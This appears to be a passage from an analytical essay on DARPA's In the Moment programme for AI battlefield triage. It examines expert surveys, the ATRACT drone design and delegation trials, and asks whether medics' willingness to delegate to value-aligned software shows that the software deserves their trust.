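One public source for the ethics panels is *SDMPH 10-year Anniversary Conference Modified Delphi Study* (Weinstein, Cuthbertson and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experts conducted around a disaster-medicine conference in December 2023. Turek presented ITM at the conference and is a co-author of the paper. In a Delphi study, participants rate statements, see the group's average and then reconsider their ratings. Here 37 experts rated 38 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) over up to three rounds. The researchers defined consensus as a standard deviation of 1.0 or less, so consensus means the experts gave similar ratings, whether or not they agreed with the statement.

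| Statement, shortened | Mean | Standard deviation | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users will not trust AI with life-or-death triage unless its values demonstrably match theirs | 6.1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The ethical issues with algorithms in mass-casualty response have not been thoroughly analysed | 5.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| AI triage algorithms should prioritise human values | 5.0 | 1.3 | No |
| Triage algorithms aligned to human values could be fully automated to make treatment decisions | 3.5 | 1.2 | No |

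The experts supported ITM's premise that people want software to share their values, but not its most ambitious use, full automation. The average of 3.5 was slightly below the midpoint, and opinions were still spread out after three rounds. These answers fit the view that shared values could be necessary for trust without being enough to justify automating the decision fully.

The survey is a weak guide to what medics in general think. The organisers invited 357 people and about a tenth took part, most of them from North America. The statements came from conference presenters, who submitted them to advance their own research. Even so, Weinstein and colleagues reported that DARPA shared the findings with ITM's contractors and would use them in panel discussions at its workshops. Kitware's description of Phase 2, which began after the survey came out, still refers to human-off-the-loop delegation.

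### Supporting the decision instead of making it

In 2022, DARPA asked for software that takes over decisions. Kitware later spoke of supporting human judgment, which is a marked change of wording. It based this partly on a design that separates evaluation from decision-making, but both steps happen inside the software, and a formula still makes the choice rather than a person.

The wording affects who is responsible for a decision. If the software only supports a medic, the medic remains responsible and the main danger is automation bias. If the software decides alone, responsibility moves to whoever delegated the decision to it. Describing the same system in both ways makes it easier for the medic and whoever delegated the decision to blame each other after a death.

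Other developers have committed more clearly to keeping a human in the loop. In *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), a team from DARPA's separate Triage Challenge said that future work would prioritise this. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed approach in ATRACT, a publicly funded British university project to build a drone that helps medics with battlefield triage. The drone finds injured soldiers with thermal and visual cameras, collects their vital signs and sends the information to a medic, who decides whom to treat first and remains responsible.

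In ATRACT, the drone helps establish the facts and the medic settles conflicts of value. A medic told that two casualties have similar vital signs, for example, would still have to decide whether guilt or unit membership should count. ITM divides the work almost the opposite way, because its software is given the facts and applies the values.

The project's ethics checklist begins with a short set of scored questions to confirm basic compliance, followed by a longer questionnaire in which developers record their ethical reasoning. Developers must document data sources, algorithms and the reasons for their choices so that others can trace a recommendation. To limit automation bias, Lee and colleagues want the drone to increase the medic's awareness without restricting the medic's judgment. They propose interfaces and training that discourage people from treating the drone as a human colleague,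 and warn about "operator removal", the gradual displacement of human judgment as automation spreads.

The design does not avoid every problem that French identifies. She distinguishes between software that gives soldiers information, such as a person's location and activity, and software that labels the person hostile, even with a percentage attached. ATRACT sends vital signs but also makes triage recommendations, which are closer to labels. Lee and colleagues also want casualty-priority rules that nobody can override, so that an enemy impersonating a commander cannot change them with false orders. That could conflict with the medic's freedom to adapt, unless the rules bind only the drone and leave the medic free to treat people in a different order.

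Lee and colleagues say the drone has not reached the testing phase, and they suggest measuring time to triage, accuracy for different wounds and the operator's workload. Those measures would not show whether medics defer to bad advice. Testing this directly would mean giving medics some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

ATRACT also assumes that a qualified medic is available to receive the information, but DARPA's small unit lacks one. Lee and colleagues expect later triage drones to have more, possibly full, autonomy, but do not address the ethics of those drones.

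## Whether willingness to delegate shows that the software deserves trust

A commander who hands triage to software needs some reason to think it will choose well. ITM's results so far suggest that people prefer software that shares their priorities, but the results are much weaker evidence that people would be right to rely on it.

### Turek's argument

Matt Turek's case for ITM starts from the lack of agreed right answers, so evaluators cannot use the software's error rate to justify trust in it. DARPA concluded in its solicitation that "a different basis for trust must be found" and proposed human attributes such as risk tolerance. In his 2024 abstract, Turek described the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust".

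The theory comes from management research by Roger Mayer and colleagues, who in 1995 defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In their model, a person weighs trust against the perceived risk and goes ahead if trust is greater. The outcome then affects how trustworthy the other party seems next time. DARPA used the alignment score as a stand-in for perceived risk, so delegation should seem less risky the closer the software's attributes are to the medic's own, though the real risk may still be high.

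Part of the argument is sensible. Someone choosing a relative to make medical decisions for them if they fall unconscious would reasonably pick one who shares their views on risk and quality of life, but they would also want one who can understand what the doctors say. Disputes over values make shared priorities more important without making competence less important. McVay and colleagues describe ITM's aim in their slides as "AI beyond competence", which suggests that the evaluation team treats competence as a starting point rather than something its own tests should establish.

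### The blinded test

In DARPA's delegation test, triage professionals would judge unlabelled decisions made by an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and an experienced human in the same scenarios. The baseline can be the same software with the attributes switched off, so any preference between the two algorithms should come from the attributes.

Professionals with no preference would choose the aligned software over the baseline about half the time, so the Phase 1 target of 60% is modest, and meeting it in a small sample would mean little. Chance alone would produce at least 12 choices out of 20 for the aligned software about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time. DARPA let the evaluation contractor decide the number of participants.

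Participants would also rate their trust on a survey scale. Evaluators would compare the ratings with the alignment scores using an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The targets were 0.3 in Phase 1 and 0.5 in Phase 2, which DARPA considered medium and strong for measures of trust.

DARPA based its percentage targets on research into triage nurses, citing three studies of how accurately staff triage patients. Some triage decisions therefore have accepted answers. Evaluators could have scored the software on those decisions as well as asking about delegation, but none of DARPA's preliminary metrics measures this.

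### What the trials found

The most detailed figures come from the undated slides by McVay and colleagues. The evaluation team recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. It measured each participant's attributes and picked the software settings that matched that person best and worst. Participants then judged decisions from aligned, misaligned and baseline software.

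They chose the aligned version over the baseline in 85% of forced choices, well above the Phase 1 target and equal to the higher of DARPA's two figures for Phase 2. Alignment correlated only weakly with reported trust, at 0.22 when the software was set on a single attribute and 0.23 when it was set on several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. DARPA's trust targets are intraclass correlations, so the comparison is inexact. An intraclass correlation is usually no higher than an ordinary correlation on the same data, so the study probably fell short of the 0.3 target.

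The two findings are compatible because a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. A medic who barely trusts the aligned software but trusts the baseline a little less still adds a choice to the 85%. The slides list no human control in this comparison, so they don't show whether participants would have preferred a colleague to both.

Earlier studies were less consistent. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes work led by Soar Technology on two attributes: how much a medic prioritizes saving the most lives, and how much they prioritize patients likely to recover well. The researchers turned each person's answers into a probability distribution and measured how far the software's distribution differed from it. In a dry run with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses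 and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers thought that about 12 questions per attribute were too few and that participants often found the scenarios unclear.

For the next study, the researchers added injury-severity scores and showed participants the options the software had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. After the researchers re-scored the study by a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both.

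These changes may simply have improved a crude measure. But changing the scoring after seeing the results gives researchers more chances to find a link, so the quality-of-life finding needs to be tested on new participants. The severity scores also make the result harder to apply in the field, where a medic may have no summary of how badly each casualty is hurt.

The British trial of October 2025 used ITM's hardware and methods. According to ParaData, a website on Britain's airborne forces, 16 Medical Regiment was among those taking part. Researchers measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, and had an AI with matching or opposing priorities act as a lead medic. Participants said whether they would trust that "medic" enough to delegate, and learned only afterwards that it was AI. This question is more informative than a choice between two algorithms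 because participants could refuse to delegate.

Dstl's March 2026 notice gives neither results nor the number of participants. The magazine Pathfinder International mentioned "early findings" about alignment between humans and AI, but no figures from the trial appear to be public. Kitware reported "higher trust ratings" from Phase 1 without giving numbers. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, an October 2025 journal article, has a positive result in its title.

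### Whether participants should know they are judging a machine

Blinding stops participants' general opinions of machines from affecting the result. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), another ITM study, reviews research suggesting that these opinions could raise or lower willingness to delegate. Bigman and Gray found that people prefer humans to make life-and-death decisions. Candrian and Scherer found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human, because the AI seemed less likely to act in its own interests. If participants knew which decisions came from software, researchers would struggle to separate these attitudes from the effect of shared priorities.

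But in real use, a medic has to know that the delegate is a machine. That knowledge may prejudice the medic, but it is also relevant evidence. A medic who sees a colleague make six sensible decisions can assume a lot about the seventh, because the colleague has had similar training and will probably notice if something unusual happens. The same six decisions by software justify fewer assumptions. Blinded participants may credit the software with abilities that only a human would have, which seems especially likely in the British trial, where the AI played a medic.

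Blinding suits the question of whether shared priorities affect people's preferences. DARPA's current programme page for *In the Moment* states that question, although it now says "super intelligence" where DARPA used to say "AI". Blinding is a poor way to find out whether medics would hand decisions to a machine, and an 85% preference should not count as evidence that they would. Researchers could study both questions by asking participants again after unblinding them. The British team could have done this at the end of its trial, but Dstl's notice doesn't mention a second question.

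### Being trusted and deserving trust

Suppose 100 professionals compare two algorithms, and both algorithms miss a casualty's falling blood pressure, a sign of internal bleeding. Sixty of the professionals prefer the aligned algorithm because they like how it treats another casualty, the person who caused the incident. The aligned algorithm would meet DARPA's Phase 1 target, even though the bleeding casualty could die whichever algorithm the unit uses.

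In a comparison from Kitware (Adams and Basharat, 2025), the baseline software treats patient A, whose abdominal wound needs more immediate attention, while the aligned software treats patient B. A professional who shares the aligned software's priorities might well delegate to it, but evaluators could not learn from that preference whether it was medically safe for patient A to wait.

People may also trust software because it makes the same mistakes they do. Imagine a medic who judges whether each of 100 casualties is stable and gets 10 wrong. One program gets the same 10 wrong, and a second gets 10 different casualties wrong. The programs are equally accurate, but the medic agrees with the first on all 100 casualties and with the second on only 80. A medic who relied on agreement would choose the first program, which repeats the medic's errors, although the second judged those 10 casualties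 correctly.

Smith and colleagues provide some evidence that agreement can increase trust even among people without medical expertise. They recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, who made triage choices and then rated decision-makers that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 among participants recruited through Reddit and 0.22 among those from Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for online tasks. The correlations for military medical staff were similar, at 0.22 and 0.23. The studies measured alignment differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the medics may have trusted decision-makers partly because they agreed with them, and not only because they could recognize good triage.

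Explanations might not solve this problem. Civilians who saw no explanation trusted the software somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations mainly reinforce trust among people who already agree with the decision, though the evidence is weak because the study found no significant interaction between agreement and explanation. If they are right, a clear explanation could make a medic more confident in software that repeats the medic's own error.

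Turek could answer that shared mistakes are irrelevant, because ITM supplies the facts and tests decisions where the dispute is over values. This is a good answer for some scenarios, but a decision can be unacceptable even when people don't agree on the right one. Medics might split evenly over whether to treat a robber or the clerk he shot, but they would all reject leaving both untreated when there was time to help one.

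In DARPA's comparison with medical imaging, the software's outline must fall within the radiologists' range, which guards against unacceptable answers. Software matched to a pool of competent medics would have similar protection, at least on the attributes that researchers measure. McVay and colleagues instead matched the software to the participant who was judging it. This removes much of the protection, because a participant's agreement with the software is then only as reliable as the participant's own judgment. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised software could amplify individual biases, such as giving severely disabled patients lower priority, and they want medical doctrine to limit how far it can adapt.

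On the page for its October 2024 podcast, DARPA described the goal as AI that "we're willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so". ITM's delegation test measures whether people are willing to trust the software. To find out whether that trust is foolish, evaluators need evidence that does not depend on the delegators' opinions. They could test the software on triage questions with accepted answers, or ask independent medics whether any of its choices were indefensible.

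McVay and colleagues also report in their slides that the attribute questionnaire predicted how participants behaved in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated casualties. This supports the claim that the attributes describe how medics act, but it is not evidence that casualties would do better if software acted the same way. DARPA planned separate experiments in which the software would receive incomplete information about a scenario. Those would test more directly whether delegation is wise, because medics in the field rarely know everything about a casualty, but no results appear to be public.
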